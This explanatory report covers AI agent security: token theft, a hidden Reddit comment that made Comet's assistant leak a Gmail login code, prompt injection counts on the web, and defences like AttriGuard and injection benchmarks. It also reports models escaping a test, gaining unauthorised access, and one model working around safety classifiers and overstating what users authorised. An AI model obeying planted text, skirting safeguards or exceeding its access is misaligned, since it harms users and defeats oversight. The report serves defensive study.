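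The developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. With the token, an attacker could change the agent's settings, including the rules on which tools it may use, and run code on the user's computer. The attacker didn't need prompt injection, because the gateway treated them as the agent's owner. Restricting the gateway to the user's computer didn't prevent the attack, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection. The developers fixed the flaw by requiring the user to confirm any new gateway address.

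Two days after the flaw entered the US database, CISA noted a published proof of concept but recorded no actual attacks, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). This early assessment can't rule out later attacks.

Thieves have also obtained OpenClaw credentials with an infostealer, a type of malware that collects saved logins and other secrets. The security company Hudson Rock found an infection that copied one user's OpenClaw configuration, including cryptographic keys and a description of the agent's principles and limits (The Hacker News, 2026). A thief with the gateway token could pose as the user's own software, or connect to the agent from elsewhere if its gateway was open to the internet. Hudson Rock thinks the malware collected the agent's files by accident while searching for ordinary secrets, but it expects criminals to build tools to target such files.

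### Counting exposed installations

Many OpenClaw users put their gateways on the public internet, where anyone could try to connect. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 of them on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token from visitors. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 in the company's first 24 hours of scanning and flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable.

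CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) argues that exposure then fell by about 53%, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 on 31 March. The fall may be real, but these figures are weak evidence for it because the first comes from SecurityScorecard and the second from Censys data. The number of exposed installations had almost tripled since Censys' own January count, although the two Censys searches also used different methods.

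None of these counts measures how many users were at risk from the token flaw. Someone running an old version on a laptop could lose their token through the browser without appearing in a scan, and a scan could count an updated installation that no longer has the flaw. CyberDesserts notes that closing the gateway to the internet removes an installation from the count but doesn't change what the agent is permitted to do.

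Other research suggests that OpenClaw's problems go beyond one bug. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined security reports on GitHub and 162 relevant Reddit posts selected from more than 25,000. It found 521 instances of weaknesses, mostly in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. These reports reflect what users and developers noticed, so they don't show how common each weakness is.

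The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the software and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In some cases, the software lost track of permissions as a request passed through several steps. In others, it checked one resource and then acted on a different one. The developers have fixed all the flaws that needed action.

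### The confused deputy

Flaws like these can make an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its permissions for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company let customers use a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could tell it where to save its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

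The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The computer checked only the compiler's rights, so the customer could change the file without breaking in or stealing a password. Hardy proposed that each request carry its own authority. When the customer named a file, the compiler would have to use the customer's permission to write to it, so an attempt to change the billing file would fail.

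A steered agent has the same problem. The sender of a hostile email has no right to search the clinic's archive, but the assistant does, and the mail service checks only the assistant's token. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler could at least identify which file name the customer had supplied, whereas a model's tool request doesn't show whether it stems from the user's instructions or the attacker's.

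The remedy still partly works if the clinic's software limits each task to one patient's correspondence. An attacker who planted text in a message could then misuse that patient's letters but not open anyone else's. The software would have to choose the patient before the model read the message, for example from the sender's address. Otherwise the attacker could influence the choice.

### Why browser rules don't restrain an agent

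Browsers have dealt with confused deputies for decades, because a browser holds the cookies for a person's bank, mail and shops while also running code from any site the person visits. The same-origin policy generally stops code on one site's page from reading another site's content. For example, a recipe site can't read the mail in the next tab, even though the browser is logged in to the mail account. Sites can make exceptions for partners they trust.

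These rules restrict the code in web pages, but not the user, who can read an address on one site and type it into another. An agent that operates the browser can do the same. It can read a page, open the mail in another tab, copy a message and paste it into a form. The browser handles each visit as an ordinary one, because the agent carries the information between sites in its context and no code from one site has to access the other.

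Sites can also block forged requests by including a secret value in their own forms. A bank, for example, can reject any payment request that lacks the value from its payment form. A hostile page can't read the value, so it can't forge the request. But an agent fills in the bank's real form, which already contains the value, so this defence doesn't stop a payment made by a hijacked agent.

Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant, demonstrated session hijacking in Perplexity's Comet browser in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account. It then read a one-time login code in their Gmail, where they were already logged in, and posted both the address and the code in a Reddit reply. An attacker who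 saw the reply could take over the Perplexity account.

The attack began with steering the agent and ended with a stolen credential. Access to the mailbox was the important step because many services email login codes and password resets, so an agent that can read mail can reach accounts that nobody connected to it. The clinic's assistant has tools for only one mailbox, but that mailbox may receive codes for the clinic's other systems.

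Chaikin and Sahib call the browser's usual protections "effectively useless" against such an attack. Those protections still stop hostile code on the Reddit page from reading the user's mail, but the agent gives an attacker another way to reach it.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and two days later Perplexity made a first repair, which Brave found incomplete the next day. The flaw seemed fixed on 13 August, but after publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. In October, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet would also follow instructions in a screenshot even when the text was too faint for a person to notice. They found a related flaw in another browser, Fellou, which passed a page's text to its model as soon as the user asked it to visit the page.

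Chaikin and Sahib did not name any victims or estimate how many people were at risk. They showed that an agent in a released product could cross from one logged-in site to another, but not how often the attack would succeed.

An agent makes lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one service to another, easier. The Drift thieves had to search stolen records for the next password, while an agent is often already logged in to the next service. The AEPD compares this movement between an agent's services to a digital "worm". The comparison is loose, because a worm copies itself to new machines, while an agent steered by an attacker may never leave one person's accounts.

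### Which controls help against theft and steering

| Control | Against a stolen credential | Against a steered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | Lets the service cancel the agent's access alone | Helps staff trace what the agent did |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what the thief can reach | Limit what the agent can do |
| Short-lived tokens | Shorten the theft, unless the thief can renew them | Help little while the agent is working |
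| Tokens bound to one device | Make a copied token useless without its key | No help |
| Logged-out browsing | Leaves fewer cookies to steal from the agent's browser | Keeps the user's accounts out of reach |
| Fast revocation | Ends the thief's access | Ends the agent's access if running tasks also stop |
| MCP session rules | Make a stolen session identifier insufficient | Little or no help |

After the Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues told companies to check Salesforce's logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection's user. Companies could do this because Drift had its own identity in those logs, whereas an assistant that runs on a receptionist's account would appear as the receptionist.

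Narrow permissions are more useful because they limit the damage from both forms of attack. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its Drift installation and all the connections in April, four months before the thefts. Removing old connections is an easy way to apply least privilege, since nobody has to predict what an agent will need.

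The AEPD's measures are more demanding. The agency suggests that extra permissions expire automatically and that agents pass privileges to one another only in workflows approved in advance. It also recommends deleting credentials from an agent's memory once they are no longer needed, and possibly asking a person before the agent uses a stored credential for a critical step. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, has a dedicated store for secrets but doesn't encrypt them, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). An infostealer could probably still read them.

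**Token lifetimes.** The AEPD also advises limiting how long an agent's credentials last and making it log in again during long sessions. An OAuth access token may expire within an hour, but many services also issue a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens without asking the user. The Drift thieves took both kinds, so short-lived access tokens would have helped less than they appear to unless the refresh tokens had also expired quickly. An attacker who steers the agent needs less than an hour, because the agent can search a mailbox and send a message in seconds.

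Unlike an ordinary access token, a token bound to a device works only with a secret key, which the rightful program uses to sign its requests. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signatures. OAuth has had a standard for this, called DPoP, since 2023.

Binding a token to a key helps only if the key is harder to steal than the token. The infostealer that Hudson Rock found took the agent's signing keys from ordinary files, so binding tokens to those keys would not have stopped that thief. Keeping the key in a security chip that never releases it would be safer, though malware on the same computer might still use the chip to sign.

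Binding a token to a device does not prevent steering, because the agent is on the right device with the right key and signs the attacker's request just as it would sign the user's. Restricting a token to known network addresses doesn't prevent steering either. Genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat any other connection with a Drift token as suspect. A customer that had enforced this list from the start would probably have blocked the thieves, but it would not have blocked a steered agent, which would have connected from an approved address.

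One defence is to keep the agent logged out of the user's accounts. Brave runs its browsing agent in a separate profile that doesn't share cookies or logins with the user's normal one. In the Comet demonstration, an agent with such a profile would have reached a password prompt at Gmail. Brave has offered the feature for early testing in all versions of its browser since May 2026, but warns that prompt injection remains a risk. The agent can still bring back false information from a hostile page, and a user who logs in to their mail inside the agent's profile loses much of the protection.

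Many businesses want their agents to stay logged in from one session to the next. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a way to do this by saving an agent's cookies. Its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) says this cuts the time to set up a session from minutes to tens of seconds for customers that run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day. A company could reduce the risk by keeping a separate profile for each task, with only the logins that task needs. An agent that reads strangers' pages could have a profile with no logins.

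Salesloft could cancel Drift's OAuth tokens centrally, so customers were protected even if they did nothing. Customers who had connected other products with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. Revocation came two days after the last exports that Larsen and colleagues mention, so it prevented further theft but couldn't recover the data already taken. Detecting the theft sooner would have helped more than cancelling the tokens faster.

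An agent may work for hours after a service checks its permissions. One lesson from the OpenClaw audit was that software should check again during a long task, so that revoking access also stops work in progress. At the clinic, a receptionist who noticed something odd and disconnected the assistant would expect it to stop immediately. If the software had checked permissions only at the start, the assistant might keep sending letters until it finished.

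**Sessions in MCP.** The Model Context Protocol has its own kind of session. A server that provides tools can give the agent's software an identifier, which the server uses to recognise later messages as part of the same exchange. If the server treated that identifier as proof of identity, anyone who stole or guessed it could pose as the user. They might also be able to insert messages that the server would deliver to the user's agent.

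The November 2025 version of the protocol's security guidance forbids servers from using sessions for authentication. Servers that require authorisation must check it on every request, and session identifiers must be too random to guess. The guidance also recommends tying each identifier to a particular user, so that it doesn't work with somebody else's login.

Another rule addresses the confused deputy problem: a server may accept only tokens issued for that server, and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. Without this rule, a token meant for the clinic's calendar might also work on its mailbox, and the mail service couldn't identify which program made the request.

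The rules apply to the connection between the agent and its tools, so they don't stop a malicious email from reaching the model. Any request the model then made would carry a valid token and the correct session identifier.

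## How much of this has happened outside security research?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, using their own accounts and test data. The evidence on how often such attacks happen falls into three grades. A demonstrated flaw, such as EchoLeak, is one that researchers exploited in a test and the supplier then repaired. Hostile text in the open is text that somebody has published or sent to steer other people's agents, whether or not any agent followed it. Confirmed harm means that a real person or organisation lost data, money or control of a system.

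Security researchers have demonstrated many flaws. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on AI tools vulnerable to prompt injection. By the middle of the month, his list included ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, according to *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025). Such reports prove that an attack can work on a product people use, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals try it, because researchers choose their targets and can keep trying until something works.

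### Injected text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of hostile text. It covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and all of these pages were on only 285 hosts.

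Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They sorted the combined total of 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
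| Stopping the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to extract data targeted only the AI system's own instructions, and the other four targeted other secrets. Another 2,141 injections were meant to protect personal information from automated reuse. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had put 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 220, under 2%, were in comments and other posts by users, the route Brave's researchers used to attack the Comet browser. Most of this text seems to come from website owners who object to AI systems collecting their content, although a site operator can also be a criminal.

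Much of it is also fairly old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection in that copy.

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues took pages containing 100 different injections, converted each page into four formats and asked 13 models to summarise them. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text but was 0.6% for closed commercial models. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, because long pages exceeded certain models' limits and those models produced no usable summary. In six runs, the model identified the injection as malicious but still followed it. The models had no tools or private data, so the test measures how often they follow injections but not how much damage an agent would do.

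Google published a study of the same archive in April 2026, with similar results. It searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

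Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or hundreds.

A month earlier, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had given a more alarming account. It concluded from its own monitoring data that attackers were actively using indirect injection as a weapon. Yet its largest category was also nonsense output, at 28.6% of injections. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, and 6.2% to trigger payments. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on. It also rates severity by the action requested, so a hidden instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent that reads it has a database to delete.

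The clearest criminal case Unit 42 has found is a scam page for "military glasses", which it first reported in December 2025. The page targeted shoppers and contained 24 prompt injection attempts meant to make an AI system that reviews adverts approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advert checker in real use.

In July, the security company Zscaler described two more campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages. These campaigns are much better evidence of criminal intent than a website owner's prank, although a live page doesn't prove that any agent paid.

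Researchers disagree about how organised these injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint thinks that the same templates on several sites suggest organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, although they saw no coordination in their data. The most common template asks for random numbers, and website owners may have copied it from one another. Shared wording is therefore weak evidence of organised crime.

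The Common Crawl studies also searched for familiar phrases, which a more careful attacker could avoid, so they were likely to find mostly crude text. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound that excludes injections in images and may miss those in languages other than English. Neither study covers email, which carried the planted text in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak. The clinic is exposed mainly through its mailbox, so its risk can't be estimated from a count of web pages.

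### Tools for sale on criminal forums

Reports in August 2026 that criminals were building tools for indirect injection drew on *Notes from Underground*, which the security company Proofpoint published in July. Proofpoint found sellers on closed forums advertising such tools by subscription. It considers the methods experimental and is unsure whether one of the samples would work as intended. The sellers presumably expect to find buyers, but the tools may not work.

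Proofpoint had not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale. It speculates that they have little reason to change because deceiving people still works so well. It expects attacks on agents to increase as agents become more common. Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), updated on 5 November, repeats that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation.

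Criminals seem to have made more progress in using agents than in attacking them. In October, the security company Bitsight reported on an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. According to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026), the tool runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the model. The owners are victims of credential theft, which did not require prompt injection against their own agents.

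### The breach reported in Spain

On 14 September 2026, the AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, announced the first personal data breach reported to the agency in which an AI agent carried out the attack. According to the affected organisation's notification, the agent first scanned generic files for weaknesses and then logged in. It searched the application for a flaw on its own and used it to change personal data and access invoices.

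According to Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, Pérez Bes cautioned that this information came from the organisation's notification and needed further analysis. The AEPD called the case a significant sign that AI-supported attacks had begun to affect real personal data, but it didn't treat one notification as a statistical trend. Pérez Bes also warned against blaming the model's supplier. An attacker's use of a particular model doesn't mean that anyone broke into the supplier's systems or that the tool was built for attacks.

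Many details remain unconfirmed. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, quotes the AEPD as saying only that the agent used a "known language model". Neither Muncaster nor Markovic identifies the organisation or the attacker, or gives the number of people affected. Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse told Muncaster that the attacker had apparently bypassed an advanced model's safety rules, but the notification as reported doesn't confirm this inference.

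The AEPD said the attack used the agent "as an instrument" to link its phases. Muncaster takes this to mean that an attacker deliberately deployed the agent. If so, this was an attack by an agent, and the organisation may not have used AI at all. Neither article mentions planted text or an agent on the victim's side, so the case isn't evidence of prompt injection.

Two disclosures in July also involved agents breaking into real organisations, as Markovic notes. Both incidents resulted from a failure to contain an agent during testing. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, reported a breach by an agent that had broken out of a safety test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet.

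The Salesloft Drift theft caused confirmed harm to many more organisations, but the thieves used stolen tokens rather than prompt injection. The direct injections against a recruitment startup's Twitter account in 2022 embarrassed the company but didn't expose anyone's mailbox. None of these cases shows a stranger's text causing an agent to harm the people whose data it could access.

### Why the counts are unreliable

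The AEPD's *informe brechas junio 2026* (2026) records 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June 2026. One case involving an agent is very few by comparison, but an organisation can report a hijacked agent only if it knows what happened. Such a case would also be hard to identify from the published categories. The AEPD's *informe brechas febrero 2026* (2026) counts breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and separately lists 183 notifications with an external origin and 164 with malicious intent. If planted text made the clinic's assistant send test results to a stranger, the breach would belong under confidentiality, external origin and malicious intent, the same categories as a theft with a stolen password.

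The totals are also poor evidence of a trend. Notifications rose from 287 in February to 786 in March, but the monthly figures alone don't show whether attacks, reporting habits or something else caused the increase.

When suppliers fix flaws on their own servers, customers have little reason to check whether anyone had already attacked them. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Cato AI Labs knows of no exploitation of ReLeak. Microsoft's statement is probably stronger evidence because the company can search its own records, while Cato's researchers would have no general way to see attacks on other companies' accounts. However, outsiders can't check how thoroughly Microsoft looked.

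A victim's records may not help much either. They can omit data sent from the supplier's servers, as in ShadowLeak, or list an agent's messages as the user's. Even with complete logs, someone would have to connect an outgoing message to a hostile email that the assistant might have read days earlier.

Incentives also skew the public record. A researcher who breaks into a famous product gains attention, and companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint sell protection against the attacks they describe. Both have reason to publish quickly and stress the danger, though that doesn't make their findings false. A company that has lost its customers' data has reason to disclose little. The public record would therefore contain many demonstrations and few victims even if real attacks were fairly common.

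### Rare attacks or unseen attacks?

Attacks on agents are probably still rare. An attacker has to guess which agent the victim uses and what it can access, whereas a phishing email can work on almost anyone. Commercial models also resist most crude injections, and Radware had to revise its email repeatedly before ShadowLeak worked reliably. Thieves usually use stolen data, for example by selling it, demanding a ransom or searching it for more passwords, and this can expose a theft even when the victim has no useful logs. A large wave of thefts through agents would probably have left more such traces.

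This reasoning works less well for an attacker who wants a few specific documents and has no reason to reveal the theft. A spy might want one company's plans, or an abusive former partner might want one patient's address. A single email could be enough, and the supplier might later fix the flaw without anyone discovering that an attacker had used it.

Mass attacks on agents therefore probably remained uncommon through most of 2026, but the number of targeted attacks is unknown. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to reduce the cost of an attack. Ready-made tools, if they work, would also let less skilled criminals attempt these attacks.

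Microsoft and OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty more than any outside researcher could. Whenever they fix a flaw, they could search their records for earlier attacks that used it, then publish how far back they looked and how many affected customers they found, even if there were none.

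## How well do training, filters and human approval stop the attacks?

Training, filters and human approval each make a prompt injection less likely to succeed, but none can rule it out. A well-trained model ignores most planted instructions, a filter catches many familiar ones, and a receptionist may notice a strange request before approving it. The clinic's remaining risk depends on how often these safeguards fail and how many chances an attacker gets.

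### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers train models to follow the operator's instructions over the user's when they conflict, and the user's over any in text that a tool returns. They create examples in which, say, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to do something else. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and not for obeying the page. After enough examples, the model tends to ignore similar orders in pages and emails it has never seen.

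This protection comes with the model, so the clinic has nothing to set up. But Ye and colleagues concluded that models mostly learn to recognise familiar attacks. Developers also can't teach models to ignore every request in outside text, because the clinic wants the assistant to act on some of them, such as a patient's request to cancel an appointment. The model has to judge which requests a patient may make, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

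A model can get better at resisting prompt injection without getting better at refusing harmful requests from its own user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported injection test, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Buyers would therefore learn little from refusal rates alone about how the model handles a hostile email.

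### Markers and classifiers

The software around the model can mark outside text before the model reads it, for example by putting a label at each end of an email and telling the model that nothing between the labels is a command. This is easy to add, but it works only if the model ignores commands between the labels, and it made no difference in Lan and colleagues' test.

A classifier is a separate program, usually a model itself, that sorts text or actions into acceptable and suspect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two kinds. One, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks what a tool returns and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The other checks the model's proposed tool calls and blocks potentially dangerous ones. Claude Code uses both by default.

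An attacker then has to get past both checks. If each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But a message that looks like routine business might fool both for the same reason, and then the second check would add little. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier by looking like routine business. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many published defences stopped nearly all attacks with familiar wording but gave limited protection when the planted text posed as part of a normal workflow.

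False alarms also limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose the clinic receives 300 messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 60 false alarms in a month of 20 working days. If the filter also caught one hostile message that month, someone who had already found 30 flagged messages harmless might not read it closely. A looser filter would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

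An agent may also work around the classifier that checks it. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved. If an attacker gave it a task, it might work around safeguards in the same way.

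### AttriGuard's check on causes

Most filters examine what a text contains, but He and colleagues designed AttriGuard to examine what caused an agent to propose a tool call. If the receptionist's request caused it, the agent should still propose the call when the emails in its context can no longer act as instructions. A call caused by a planted instruction should disappear.

AttriGuard (He and colleagues) tests this by running each step twice. The agent first proposes a tool call after reading the user's task, its own earlier actions and everything its tools have returned. AttriGuard then gives the same model the same task and actions, but with an edited version of the tool results that keeps the information and weakens anything that could act as a command. It allows the original call only if the model makes much the same call again.

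This sounds simple, but a careless version would block too much or too little:

- Two runs of a model can drift apart for harmless reasons. AttriGuard therefore gives the second run the real history of actions, so that any difference comes from the editing.
- Heavy editing can remove facts that the task needs, while light editing can leave a disguised command in place. AttriGuard uses several versions, from lightly to heavily edited.
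- Models rarely word a request the same way twice. AttriGuard compares the meaning of the two calls, so a slightly different subject line should pass but a different recipient should not.

Suppose the receptionist asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and a planted passage makes the assistant request a search of the archive. In the second run, the passage no longer has this effect, so the assistant only writes the summary, and AttriGuard blocks the search. If the receptionist instead asks the assistant to send a patient's results to the specialist named in a referral letter, the edited letter still contains the name and address, so the assistant should make the same request both times.

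In tests by He and colleagues with four models and two sets of simulated tasks, AttriGuard stopped every attack. The attacks covered four categories and did not adapt to the defence. The agents lost about 3% of their usefulness and processed about twice as much text, which would roughly double the cost of running the model. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before it reads outside content, also stopped every attack, but it reduced usefulness by about 20% and processed about five times as much text.

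The AttriGuard paper excludes attacks that need no tool call, such as text that biases a written review. AttriGuard would probably not stop EchoLeak either, because Copilot only wrote an answer and the browser then sent out the data. The data injections that Choi and colleagues studied might also survive AttriGuard's editing, since they contain false information rather than commands it could weaken.

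He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user lets outside text decide the action completely, for example by telling an agent to do everything on a to-do list that a stranger can edit. This is a serious problem for the clinic because, when its assistant answers routine mail on its own, the clinic's only standing request is something like "deal with what patients ask", and the patient's email supplies the rest. A check that separates the user's wishes from a stranger's works best when the user has asked for something specific.

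### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues used, has been a common test of these defences since 2024. Each case combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask an agent to go through bank transactions, one of which contains planted text meant to make the agent send money elsewhere. A program checks which tools the agent called and, where possible, the final state of the simulated accounts. It also records whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing to do anything.

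Researchers usually run AgentDojo with a fixed set of attacks, which makes results easy to compare. But Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security.

In an adaptive test, the attacker, often a program, tries a message, sees what happened, revises the message and tries again. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that published defences against prompt injection failed against adaptive attackers.

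He and colleagues based their adaptive test on that work. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the agent, the defence and the user's task, and let it see all inputs and outputs. With Google's Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, the attacker succeeded against AttriGuard 6.6% of the time. Other defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed 29.5% to 82.0% of the time. The gap is large, but a defence's designers may not be the best people to break it, so an attack by a rival team would be better evidence.

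Nobody outside a laboratory is likely to know as much as this attacker. He and colleagues contrast this attacker with a "realistic" one who knows nothing about the agent, its defences or the user's task and can't see the results. But that description underestimates attackers who, like Radware's researchers, can practise on a product anyone can buy.

### Published success rates

The system card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The benchmark has 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on many models. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the planted instruction, for example by sending out private data, deleting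 files or making a payment.

Without its special safeguards against injection, Fable 5.1 followed 0.1% of the attacks when the attacker had one attempt. The chance of at least one success rose to 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs. Most successes involved screen control, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The tool-use result is the most relevant to the clinic's assistant, which uses dedicated mail tools. An agent that operated the same mailbox through screen control might be easier to attack.

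Anthropic and OpenAI have published other rates. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder those for Opus 5, and Digital Applied (2026) those for Fable 5. The failure rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol is converted from the score in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which model is safer.

| Model | Test | Attacker's success |
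|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Screen control, without safeguards | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Gray Swan's fixed attacks, without special safeguards | 0.1% in one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
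| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

GPT-6 Sol failed only 0.01% of the time when the attack was direct, according to Cross. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 also succeeded more often through tools and outside content than in the chat. A company that quoted only its direct-injection score would mislead the clinic, because strangers reach the assistant by email.

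Changing the test can also greatly change the measured success rate. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the later card for Fable 5.1, the figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed how its other safety filters operated during the test. The rate for the same model more than doubled, apparently mostly because the attacks were newer or harder.

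Similarly, Fable 5.1's low rate of 1.0% measures only how well it resists attacks that people developed against other models. Contestants tailor their messages to the model they are attacking, so models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark. To make the comparison fair, Anthropic reports only models that were not targets. An attacker who worked on Fable 5.1 itself would probably succeed more often.

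Anthropic's browser test for Fable 5.1 works in a similar way. The attacks come from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic notes that they still succeed against newer models without additional safeguards. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is a good result, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter.

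On the expanded Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 6.5% of the time against Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, released less than three months later. The rate for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Developers can therefore greatly reduce the risk, at least from known kinds of attack. But Anthropic's separate behavioural audit found that Fable 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Planted text often claims false authority, so this might matter when attackers try something new.

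### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Since an email costs almost nothing to send, a clinic could receive a hundred attempts in a week.

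Real attempts often share the same weakness, so they are not independent. A model that has ignored one message will probably ignore a similar one, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula implies. In the test of Opus 4.6, attackers needed 200 attempts to reach a 79% success rate. Eight would have been enough if each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of succeeding.

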